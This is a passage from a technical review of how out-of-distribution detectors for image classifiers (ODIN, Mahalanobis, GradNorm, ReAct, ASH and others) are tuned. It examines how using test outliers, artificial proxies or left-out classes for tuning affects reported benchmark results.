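| Vyas and colleagues | the dataset | shrunk scenes from iSUN and from LSUN |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | how the outliers were made or collected | uniform noise and Gaussian noise |
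| Yang and colleagues, ImageNet | the dataset, except for OpenImage-O | two parts of OpenImage-O |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR | the classes | two groups of TinyImageNet classes |

Zhang and colleagues' rule is easy to check against a list of labels, but images with different labels can still come from one source. When a detector is tuned on 20 TinyImageNet classes, the tuning images share their size, processing and photographic style with the TinyImageNet test outliers, so this test falls somewhere between same-dataset and cross-dataset tuning.

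The benchmark's results suggest that a shared source can matter. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC by eight points on near outliers, from 80.3% to 88.3%, but by less than four on far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score on near outliers to the similarity between Outlier Exposure's training outliers and TinyImageNet, even though the two share no classes. Choosing one or two settings should benefit less from such a similarity than training a whole network does, but fitting the Mahalanobis detector's regression might benefit more.

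Outliers of the same kind can also need different settings. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ODIN needed one $\varepsilon$ for cropped LSUN scenes and another for shrunk ones, but the same $\varepsilon$ for shrunk TinyImageNet objects and shrunk iSUN scenes. For this detector, whether the images were cropped or shrunk mattered more than what they showed.

One could instead define the difference between two outlier sets by its effect on the detector. If $\theta_j$ is the best setting for outlier set $j$, then $e_k(\theta_j) - e_k(\theta_k)$ is the error that tuning on set $j$ adds to a test on set $k$. A designer wants to know this quantity, but measuring it requires the test outliers. It also depends on the detector and on which of the two sets is used for tuning. Tuning on one set can add little error to a test on the other while the reverse adds a lot, as happened with LSUN and SVHN for the Mahalanobis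 detector in Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests.

Defenders of a fixed benchmark can argue that it compares detectors on equal terms even if its tuning outliers are imperfect. Under OpenOOD v1.5, every team tunes on the same 1,000 TinyImageNet images, so none can choose outliers that suit its own detector or use different settings for each test. This fixes much of what was wrong with the original comparisons.

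Even when every detector is tuned on the same outliers, the choice of outliers can still favor some detectors. A detector with many settings may gain more from the same 1,000 images, and a different fixed set could change which detector wins, since Mondal and colleagues found that the ranking of recent detectors changes with the tuning set. Readers can avoid part of the problem by looking at the test sets separately. For CIFAR, the far group (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes) shares no classes or source with the tuning outliers. For ImageNet, readers would first have to remove OpenImage-O from the far group.

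## Can a detector be tuned without any real outliers?

Most of the protocols described so far require someone to collect outliers. Designers who have none can fix the settings in advance, choose them using in-distribution images, make artificial outliers, or build a detector that has nothing to tune. Each approach relies on an assumption about outliers that fails on some datasets.

### Fixed defaults

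ODIN needs a temperature and a perturbation size, and the Mahalanobis detector needs a perturbation size and layer weights. The obvious defaults are $T=1000$, $\varepsilon=0$ and equal weights for all layers.

The default temperature, $T = 1000$, is the best justified. The ranking of images hardly changes once $T$ is above about 100, so the exact value matters little. On photographs, Liang and colleagues' searches almost always chose 1000. *Generalized ODIN*, which includes outlier-free versions of both detectors, fixes $T$ at 1000 for this reason. The default fails when outliers have a larger mean logit gap than in-distribution images, as random noise did with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet.

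Setting $\varepsilon=0$ turns the perturbation off, so the detector runs faster and no longer depends on how steep the score is on unknown outliers. The effect on detection performance varies. Temperature scaling alone gave most of ODIN's gain on CIFAR-10 in the original paper, but almost no gain on average in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. For the Mahalanobis detector, setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives up the 38 points of TNR95 that Lee and colleagues gained by tuning the perturbation on SVHN images.

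Equal layer weights rule out the negative weights that a regression can learn from one type of outlier. However, they don't give the layers equal influence. In a layer with $d$ features, the average squared distance from a training image to its own class mean is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-\hat{\mu}_{y_i}\right)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\left(f(x_i)-\hat{\mu}_{y_i}\right) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\hat{\Sigma}\right) = d$$

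A layer with 512 features therefore contributes distances of around 512, and a layer with 64 features around 64. The wide layers, usually the late ones, tend to dominate the sum, although early layers were often better at detecting LSUN and TinyImageNet in Lee and colleagues' DenseNet. Dividing each layer's score by its number of features, $d$, would even out the averages without using any outliers.

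### Choosing the perturbation size on in-distribution images

*Generalized ODIN* replaces ODIN's search for $\varepsilon$ with a rule that needs only a set $V$ of in-distribution validation images:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in V} S(\hat{x}_{\varepsilon})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\varepsilon}$ is the image after a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, and $S$ is the detection score. The rule compares six values of $\varepsilon$ (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08). Because these are far apart, the team suggests halving the chosen value if it might be too large. The rule uses no class labels and gives one $\varepsilon$ for all outlier sets. It always applies some perturbation, because the list doesn't include zero.

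The reasoning starts from Liang and colleagues' observation that the perturbation usually raises the scores of in-distribution images more than those of outliers. The team argues that a value raising the in-distribution scores a lot "should be sufficient to create a distinction in score". This doesn't follow, because the same value might raise the outliers' scores just as much. The following numbers are invented.

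| $\varepsilon$ | Mean score, in-distribution | Mean score, outliers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The rule chooses 0.01, where the in-distribution mean is highest and the two groups are closest together.

Under the earlier approximation, a small perturbation raises an image's log-score by $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's norm. If this held at every step size, a larger $\varepsilon$ would always give higher scores, and the rule would always choose the largest value on the list. It chooses a smaller one only because the approximation breaks down and the scores start to fall. The rule therefore finds roughly how large $\varepsilon$ can get before in-distribution scores fall, but ODIN's best $\varepsilon$ also depends on how steep the score is on the outliers.

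### Decomposed confidence

The paper combines this rule with a new kind of classifier. An ordinary softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, as if every image were in-distribution. If $d_{\text{in}}$ means "the image is in-distribution", the definition of conditional probability gives

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

In the paper's example, an outlier has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and in the predicted class. Both probabilities are low, but their ratio is 0.9, so the classifier looks confident.

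The new classifier computes each logit as a fraction modeled on this one, $f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x)$, where $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every class. The detection score is the largest $h_i(x)$. The team tried three formulas for $h_i$: an inner product (DeConf-I), a negative squared Euclidean distance (DeConf-E) and a cosine (DeConf-C).

The team says the classifiers' structure doesn't guarantee that $h_i$ and $g$ behave like the two probabilities, and training doesn't enforce it either, because it uses only the ordinary classification loss. When DeConf-I was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with shrunk TinyImageNet photographs as the outliers, using $g$ as the detection score gave an AUROC of 50.1%, about the same as guessing. The new classifiers also have to be trained from scratch and can be less accurate. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was 78.5% accurate with the ordinary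 classifier and 75.8% with DeConf-C.

The paper's supplement gives results for these classifiers with and without the perturbation, which lets readers check the rule for $\varepsilon$. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet, first without the perturbation and then with it. The middle column gives the average over the five sets of photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN.

| Classifier and training data | TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN | SVHN |
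|---|---|---|
| DeConf-I, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% → 98.6% | 98.3% → 96.8% |
| DeConf-E, CIFAR-10 | 97.8% → 98.5% | 97.5% → 96.1% |
| DeConf-C, CIFAR-10 | 97.1% → 97.0% | 98.6% → 97.8% |
| DeConf-I, CIFAR-100 | 81.2% → 87.4% | 89.6% → 89.2% |
| DeConf-E, CIFAR-100 | 93.9% → 95.7% | 91.5% → 93.8% |
| DeConf-C, CIFAR-100 | 92.3% → 95.4% | 93.6% → 93.2% |

The perturbation helps with objects and scenes on CIFAR-100 but makes little difference to them on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it lowers the score in five of six cases, but never by more than 1.5 points. In these tests, choosing $\varepsilon$ without outliers did little harm and sometimes improved detection a lot.

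In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) object that *Generalized ODIN*, which is tuned without outliers, used the same CIFAR validation images for tuning and testing, which may have inflated its results. (*Generalized ODIN* appeared in 2020, so they must have added the criticism in a revision.) The description of the experiments in *Generalized ODIN* supports the objection, since it lists the in-distribution validation set both as the data for choosing $\varepsilon$ and as the in-distribution half of the test. The effect is probably small, because the rule chooses among only six values and uses a mean over thousands of images, which varies little by chance. Macêdo and colleagues add that the validation images should have been taken from the training set, which would presumably have lowered both classification accuracy and detection scores.

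### Original and outlier-free versions

*Generalized ODIN* compares the original detectors, tuned on each test dataset, with versions that use no outliers. The outlier-free ODIN uses $T=1000$, and the outlier-free Mahalanobis detector weights all layers equally. Both use the new rule for $\varepsilon$. The table gives TNR95 for DenseNets.

| Training data | Test outliers | ODIN, original → outlier-free | Mahalanobis, original → outlier-free | DeConf-C, outlier-free |
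|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.4% → 51.9% | 95.0% → 90.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.2% → 59.2% | 97.2% → 91.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2% → 48.7% | 90.8% → 90.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 42.6% → 59.4% | 86.6% → 82.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.2% → 64.0% | 91.4% → 82.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.6% → 35.3% | 82.5% → 43.3% | 77.0% |

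On average, ODIN falls from 71.5% to 53.1% and the Mahalanobis detector from 90.6% to 80.2%. DeConf-C averages 91.9%, slightly more than the Mahalanobis detector tuned on the test datasets.

These differences don't measure the value of outliers precisely. The team copied the original scores from Lee and colleagues' paper, so those scores come from different trained networks. That probably explains why ODIN appears to gain 17 and 23 points on CIFAR-100 when it is tuned without TinyImageNet and LSUN.

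With equal weights, the Mahalanobis detector's worst loss, on CIFAR-100 with SVHN, is also larger than its loss under adversarial tuning, which gave 62.2% for the same pairing. Equal weights are therefore not always safer, even though a regression trained on the wrong images can give very poor results.

On CIFAR-10, outlier-free ODIN had a lower AUROC than the maximum softmax probability on five of six sets of photographs with the DenseNet, and on all six with the ResNet. On SVHN, the ResNet's AUROC was 87.7% with the baseline and 63.9% with ODIN. The paper describes both outlier-free versions as significantly better than the baseline, but that is not true of ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10.

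The team also tested larger images from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. They trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 classes and used everything else as outliers. The outlier-free Mahalanobis detector had a lower AUROC than the baseline on six of the seven DomainNet outlier sets, although it detected random noise almost perfectly. Outlier-free ODIN had a higher AUROC than the baseline on six of the seven.

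The exception for ODIN was photographs of the other 172 classes, which differed from the training images only in what they showed. On these, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 75.1%, compared with 69.9% for ODIN, 69.8% for DeConf-C and 53.6% for the Mahalanobis detector. So the settings chosen without outliers, which had worked on small images, made detection worse when only the classes were new.

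### Artificial outliers

Designers who want to keep the original search can run it on proxy outliers made by a computer. To make an adversarial image with the single-step attack FGSM, they take an in-distribution image $x$ with its true label $y$ and compute

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. This moves every pixel value in the direction that makes the true label less likely. The change may be invisible to a person. Mondal and colleagues argue that such images can still stand for outliers, because the perturbation moves them to regions where training images are rare. But an adversarial image of a dog is still a photograph of a dog with a faint pattern added, while a house number differs from the training data in visible ways. As reported earlier, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector both lost ground on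 average when Lee and colleagues tuned them on adversarial images.

Gaussian noise is the opposite kind of proxy. Every pixel is an independent random number, so the image contains no objects, edges or textures. It is easy to make and needs no labels or gradients, but few natural outliers look like it.

Corrupted photographs lie between these extremes. A designer can blur an image, add noise, change its colours, or cut it into patches and shuffle them. Most of the altered CIFAR-10 images that Hendrycks and colleagues used to tune Outlier Exposure are of this kind. The choice of corruption is also an assumption about how outliers differ from ordinary images. Shuffled patches keep a photograph's colours and textures but break up the object, so they may favour settings that detect strange shapes, while blurred images may favour settings that detect missing detail.

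Each of these proxies has a strength that someone must choose: the size of the adversarial step, the standard deviation of the noise, the width of the blur or the number of patches. Techapanurak and colleagues point out that tuning on adversarial images therefore still requires choosing a setting, and that Lee and colleagues do not discuss how to choose the step size.

The corruption can be too weak or too strong. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog is still a normal photograph, and settings that reject it may reject ordinary images too. If the corruption is very strong, many settings may separate the corrupted images from the ordinary ones perfectly, so there is no basis for choosing among them.

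Mondal and colleagues propose to choose the strength automatically. For each strength, they find the best settings and test them on new proxies of the same strength. They then keep the strength with the best detection score. For noise they compare standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128 on the 256-step brightness scale, and for adversarial images they compare steps of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. This makes the procedure repeatable, but a high score can mean either that the settings are good or that the proxies are easy to detect. The rule may therefore pick the strength with the easiest proxies.

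### Detectors with little or nothing to tune

Some designers avoid the problem by removing the settings. The cosine detector of Techapanurak and colleagues replaces a network's last layer. If $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of features and $\mathbf{w}_i$ the list of weights for class $i$, the new logit is

$$s \cos\theta_i, \qquad \cos\theta_i = \frac{\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{f}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert}$$

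The detection score is the largest cosine. The scale $s$ acts as an inverse temperature during training, and the team found that a fixed value would need tuning. With shrunk TinyImageNet images as the outliers, a scale of 32 gave an AUROC of 96.5% on CIFAR-10 but 89.0% on CIFAR-100, while a scale of 64 gave 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 95.7% on CIFAR-100. The network therefore learns to compute $s$ from each image's features.

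This removes the setting, but other choices still affect detection. With a learned scale, AUROC was 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 91.3% on CIFAR-100. Removing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) from the last layer raised it to 97.7% and 95.8%. The team made this comparison on TinyImageNet, which is also one of the outlier sets in their main results. Someone who uses the finished detector needs no outliers, but its designers had seen how each version performed on some of the test outliers.

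Macêdo and colleagues change the training loss instead. Their IsoMax loss uses logits based on the distance from the image's features to a learned centre $\mathbf{p}_i$ for each class:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-E_s \lVert \mathbf{f}-\mathbf{p}_i \rVert\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-E_s \lVert \mathbf{f}-\mathbf{p}_j \rVert\right)}$$

The constant $E_s$ is 10 during training and 1 afterwards, which is equivalent to training at temperature 0.1 and testing at temperature 1. A network trained this way can classify accurately even though its test-time probabilities are almost even across classes. The detection score is the negative entropy, $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which uses all the class probabilities and is higher when they are less even.

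Setting $E_s$ to 10 can be justified without outliers. The team tried values of 1, 3 and 10 on SVHN and found that 10 already made the probabilities nearly as even as possible. But they also plotted detection scores for the same networks, so they could see that 10 worked well on outliers.

IsoMax with the entropy score had an average TNR95 of 73.5%, compared with 47.6% for an ordinary classifier with the maximum softmax probability, on the same 18 combinations of training data, network design and outliers that Lee and colleagues used. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The gain in TNR95 was very uneven. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the outliers, TNR95 rose only from 20.6% to 23.4%.

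Macêdo and colleagues also compared IsoMax with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, both tuned on adversarial images. IsoMax had a higher AUROC than ODIN on all 18 pairings, but it beat the Mahalanobis detector on only five. It runs much faster because it skips the perturbation, which alone takes more than ten times as long as an ordinary classification on a CPU and about four times as long on a GPU. The cosine detector and IsoMax both require a newly trained network, so neither can be added to an existing classifier as ODIN can.

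Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, which works with an existing network. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if one trained the network to give all $C$ classes equal probability. The score is the 1-norm of that gradient, which simplifies to

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{CT}\left(\sum_{i} \lvert f_i \rvert\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{C} \lvert 1 - C\,p_j \rvert\right)$$

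Here the $f_i$ are the features that enter the last layer and the $p_j$ are the class probabilities at temperature $T$. An image scores high if it has large features and a confident prediction.

A default temperature that suits one detector can be wrong for another. GradNorm's default is 1, while ODIN's is 1000. When the GradNorm team varied $T$ from 0.5 to 1024, performance was best at 1. They explain that the last factor in GradNorm's score approaches zero at high temperatures. That can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking every score by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. The temperature must also change which images have larger values of that factor.

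With an ImageNet classifier and four outlier sets, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 77.0% for the maximum softmax probability, 73.0% for ODIN and 81.7% for the Mahalanobis detector. Using gradients from all layers instead of only the last one raised GradNorm's figure to 69.4%. Its developers compared layers, norms and temperatures on the same four outlier sets used for the headline result. So although GradNorm has no settings left to tune, part of its lead also comes from choices informed by the test outliers.

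Sastry and Oore use Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together in an image. Their detector stores the smallest and largest values seen in training images and measures how far a new image falls outside these ranges. To combine layers, it divides each layer's deviation by the average deviation on in-distribution validation images. This avoids the imbalance caused by equal weights without fitting a regression on outliers. With a detector trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on iSUN outliers, TNR95 was 99.3% using ranges and 97.1% using means and variances instead.

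### Left-out classes compared with artificial outliers

Mondal and colleagues (February 2026) studied how to tune detectors that still have settings. They started from the finding that the ranking of recent detectors by FPR95 changes with the tuning set, which they saw on OpenOOD's datasets with two network designs.

Their alternative is the procedure from the previous section, which trains copies of the network without some classes and tunes the detector on images from the omitted classes. In the experiments, the search uses Bayesian optimisation to look for the settings with the highest AUROC, averaged over the network copies and their tuning sets. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

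For CIFAR-10, the team trained 50 networks, leaving out between one and five classes, with ten random picks for each number. It trained 80 networks for CIFAR-100, 12 for the 200-class version of ImageNet, and 30 for one network design on full ImageNet.

The comparison covers five detectors that work on a trained network's features:

- ReAct cuts off every feature at a maximum value.
- ASH sets the smaller features to zero and adjusts the rest.
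- KNN measures the distance to the $K$-th nearest training image.
- VRA sets small features to zero, adds a constant to medium ones and cuts off large ones.
- PLF passes every feature through a function made of three straight segments. Two members of the team had helped to design it.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the six CIFAR or five ImageNet test sets. The three figures in each cell come from tuning on Gaussian noise, adversarial images and left-out classes, in that order.

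| Detector (number of settings) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6 | 79.8 / 81.8 / 81.5 |
| ASH (1) | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 | 83.0 / 82.4 / 82.7 |
| KNN (1) | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6 | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6 | 71.0 / 71.0 / 71.3 |
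| VRA (3) | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 | 81.0 / 80.4 / 81.1 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 80.0 / 77.8 / 80.8 |

For VRA and PLF, tuning on left-out classes gave the best average on all five benchmarks. Tuning on noise caused the largest losses. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and handwritten digits as the outliers, PLF had an AUROC of 51.8% when tuned on noise, barely better than guessing, and 78.7% when tuned on left-out classes. The team suggests that detectors with more settings overfit to artificial outliers, and the table is consistent with that.

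For detectors with only one setting, the choice of substitute for real outliers mattered less, and no option was consistently best. Left-out classes were never the best option for ASH. Noise worked best for ReAct on both ImageNet benchmarks with a ResNet, and the ReAct paper had also used noise to tune it for ImageNet.

The paper's text says that, for ImageNet with the larger ResNet, PLF had its highest AUROC on all five test sets when tuned on left-out classes, but its table shows this for only three. Tuning on noise was better on the other two, clearly for textures (95.4% against 90.3%) and slightly for OpenImage-O.

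The team also compared left-out classes with the real outliers that OpenOOD provides for tuning, and called the results "generally comparable". Across five detectors and four benchmarks, left-out classes gave a higher AUROC in 12 of 20 comparisons on near outliers, but in only four of 20 on far ones. For PLF on full ImageNet, AUROC rose from 76.8% to 78.1% on near outliers and fell from 95.3% to 91.9% on far ones. This counts against the team's hypothesis that a detector tuned on hard cases will also catch easy ones. (On ImageNet, OpenOOD's tuning outliers have an advantage on the far group, which includes other images from the same dataset.)

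The rule for choosing how many classes to leave out doesn't always pick the best number either. On the 200-class ImageNet, it chose ten for PLF and ASH, which gave the lowest average test score of the four numbers tried. PLF scored 87.1% with ten classes left out and 88.0% with 30. As with the strength of artificial outliers, the rule compares scores from tasks that may differ in difficulty. The loss was small, and the team found that most detectors' scores changed only slightly across the range.

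Most of the computation goes into training the copies, which the team considers manageable for image classifiers but heavy for large language models or for networks that label every pixel. They tested only convolutional networks, and their five detectors did not include ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector. If the number of settings matters as much as these results suggest, tuning on left-out classes instead of artificial outliers would improve the Mahalanobis detector, which has a weight for every layer, more than ODIN.

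## Do later detectors and benchmarks still use the test outliers?

By 2021, researchers proposing new detectors were objecting to rivals that had learned from the test outliers. A 2020 detector by Lee and AlRegib trains a classifier on network gradients from ordinary images and from the outlier datasets. Huang and colleagues, who introduced GradNorm, wrote that this "can unfairly overfit the test data", and for their own comparison they retrained the detector with random noise as the outliers. They also tuned the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images and gave ODIN one setting per training dataset instead of one per test. Test outliers can still influence a detector without ODIN's original search.

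### How five later detectors got their settings

Three detectors change a trained network's features before computing the energy score, $\log\sum_i \exp f_i(x)$, which is a smooth version of the largest logit. Mondal and colleagues tested two of them, ReAct and ASH. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps the features at a value that $p$ per cent of in-distribution features fall below. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), sets the lowest $p$ per cent of an image's features to zero, then leaves the others alone (ASH-P), makes them all equal (ASH-B) or scales them up (ASH-S).

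SCALE, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, keeps every feature $a_j$ and multiplies them all by $\exp(r)$, where

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p} a_j}$$

and $P_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of that image's features. If the features above the percentile hold half the total, $r$ is 2 and the factor is 7.4. If they hold 80%, the factor is only 3.5. In-distribution images tend to have less of their total in the top features, so SCALE raises their scores more.

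In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) measure how close an image is to its $N$ nearest training images in the feature space of a separate network. They do not use the classifier.

| Detector | What is adjustable | Data used to set it | Same source as test outliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm (2021) | layers, norm, temperature | variants compared on the four ImageNet test sets | yes |
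| ReAct (2021) | percentile $p$ | Gaussian noise | no |
| ASH (2022) | percentile $p$, variant, layer | "best performing" $p$ given per training dataset, without naming the outliers | unclear |
| SCALE (2023) | percentile $p$ | AUROC plotted against $p$, without naming the outliers | unclear |
| Nearest training images (2025) | $N$, distance limit | a separate split, apparently from ImageNet-V2 | yes, for one of two tests |

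"Unclear" is not evidence of misuse, because ASH could have chosen $p$ on noise, as ReAct did. ASH reports fairly steady results for $p$ between 60 and 90. It also lists one value per variant and training dataset, so unlike ODIN, it did not choose a new setting for every test.

Tuning on the test outliers would not have helped ReAct much. Sun and colleagues tried seven values of $p$ on noise images and chose 90. They later published the average FPR95 on the four real test sets for all seven values, and 90 was again the best, at 31.4%. The neighbouring values, 85 and 95, gave 34.1% and 35.4%, still far below the 58.4% of the energy score without ReAct. A poor choice could have made ReAct worse than the energy score alone, though, since $p = 65$ gave 74.6%.

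Large comparisons of detectors can also use tuning outliers that are related to the test outliers. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of them trained on data with some wrong labels. They split 12 ImageNet classes at random, using six for tuning and the other six as one of seven test sets. The tuning images share a source with that test set but no classes. The team reports the median over the seven sets, which limits this set's influence on the result.

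### "Best parameters" for ODIN in a 2025 paper

Kazanskii and Kasianov compare their detector with ODIN on ImageNet and say they followed the standard protocol that Liang and colleagues introduced in the ODIN paper eight years earlier. To find ODIN's "best parameters", they tried nine combinations of $T$ (1, 10 or 100) and $\varepsilon$ (0, 0.001 or 0.002) and kept the one with the highest AUROC on what they call the adjustment split. This split appears to be 75% of ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the ImageNet classes. The other 25% supplies their "internal" test outliers, and ObjectNet supplies the "external" ones. If this reading of the split is right, the internal result comes from same-dataset tuning and the external one from cross-dataset tuning.

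The search gained very little. With a ResNet-101 it selected $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$ for both tests, which makes the row labelled "ODIN" identical to the maximum softmax probability. Its AUROC was 62.3% on the internal test and 88.9% on the external one.

For DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, the listed temperature is 1 for the internal test and 10 for the external test. A single search on one adjustment split would give only one temperature, so these values do not fit the protocol as described. The test is also unusual because the images from both sets show classes that the classifier knows, so they would not be outliers under the semantic definition of Salehi and colleagues.

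### Choosing designs on public test sets

A team can fix its validation set in advance and still learn from the test outliers by trying several designs and publishing the one that scores best on the usual tests. Suppose $m$ designs are equally good on average over all types of outlier, but each one's FPR95 varies between types with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the team tests them on $G$ types and keeps the best, its score will look better than it should by about

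$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{G}}\,c_m$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten designs, four types of outlier and $\sigma = 6$ points, $c_m$ is 1.54 and the bias is about 4.6 points. Real designs are often variations on one another, so their errors are not independent and the bias is usually smaller.

Published results for GradNorm allow a rough check. Its score is a norm of a gradient, $\left(\sum_i |g_i|^q\right)^{1/q}$, and Huang and colleagues reported its FPR95 for ten values of the exponent $q$. For each test set, the last row of the table uses the exponent with the lowest average FPR95 on the other three sets.

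| Exponent $q$ | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 67.4% | 41.5% | 56.6% |
| 0.8 | 66.3% | 54.5% | 69.0% | 33.4% | 55.8% |
| 1 (published choice) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 61.4% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 85.2% | 76.8% |
| Chosen on the other three sets | 66.3% | 54.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 62.8% |

The best competing method in the paper, the energy score, averages 71.0%, so GradNorm leads by 16 points with the published exponent and by 8 points when the exponent is chosen without the test set. In AUROC, the lead also shrinks by roughly half, from 3.6 points to 1.7. SUN and Places both consist of scenes, but leaving them out together results in the same choices of exponent.

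This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The exponents 0.8 and 1 are almost tied on average, so leaving out one set easily tips the choice the wrong way, as in the earlier invented example with settings A and B. An exponent of 1 is also a natural default that the team might have picked without looking at any outliers. The choice of layer is clearer, because the paper gives the last layer's scores on the four test sets as a reason for using it in the main results. (It also mentions that the last layer is cheap to compute.)

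GradNorm also did well on some outliers that were not part of those comparisons. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and the same defaults, its FPR95 was 17.8% on SVHN and 0.2% on cropped LSUN, compared with 20.9% and 2.3% for the best rival on each. But on another set of scenes, it was 12 points worse than ODIN. Its design is not just fitted to the four ImageNet sets, even if its lead on them somewhat overstates its advantage.

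Selection can also build up from one paper to the next. GradNorm, ReAct and ASH all use the same four ImageNet outlier sets. On these sets, with the same kind of ResNet, the best average FPR95 fell from 56.5% for ODIN to 31.4% for ReAct and 22.7% for ASH-B. For CIFAR, Djurisic et al. and Xu et al. used six outlier sets, three of which (cropped LSUN, shrunk LSUN and iSUN) go back to the ODIN paper. A new detector that did badly on these sets would have had trouble getting published, so some selection probably occurred even if every team tuned its own settings carefully.

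The test sets can also influence the theory behind a detector. SCALE grew out of an attempt to explain why ASH works. The explanation assumes that features follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero, and Xu and colleagues checked this on ImageNet and on all five outlier sets in their main ImageNet test. They then found that ASH's scaling raised AUROC while its pruning lowered it, so they dropped the pruning. Checking an assumption reveals much less about the test sets than fitting a regression does, but if the explanation had failed on these five sets, it presumably would not have led to a published detector.

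Readers can also select on the test results, by picking the better variant of a method for each dataset. With the ResNet, ASH-S does better on iNaturalist and Textures, and ASH-B does better on SUN and Places. Each variant averages about 22.8% across the four datasets. Picking the better one for each dataset would give an average of 19.7%, which neither variant achieves on its own.

Selecting designs on a flawed test set can favour the wrong ones. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several outlier sets and found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images. ReAct accepts 33.9% of Places images as in-distribution, and ASH-B accepts 33.5%. Even if every image they accept contains an ImageNet object, both detectors reject more than two in five of the Places images that contain one, but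 only 5% of ImageNet's own test images. A design that recognised known objects better could therefore score worse on Places.

### Do the gains shrink on newer outlier sets?

If researchers have fitted their detectors to the public test sets, those detectors should lose some of their lead when tested on outliers collected later. Bitterwolf and colleagues built such a set, NINCO, from 64 classes and checked each of its 5,879 images for ImageNet objects. They found that many detectors, including ReAct, did not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability across a wide range of networks.

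Detectors based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, compare an image with the names of the known classes and need no further training. They had looked promising in earlier studies, but on NINCO they could not compete with ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

This looks like the expected loss, but it may not be because the images are new. When the team removed images with known objects from samples of eleven older outlier sets, it reached broadly the same conclusions about detectors and networks as on NINCO. The networks also differ from those in the original papers. For instance, Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results come from two convolutional networks, while the NINCO study includes many transformers.

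The choice of network mattered just as much on the simple artificial images the team added as "unit tests". With one ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability rejected them all. With a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, both detectors rejected all of these images.

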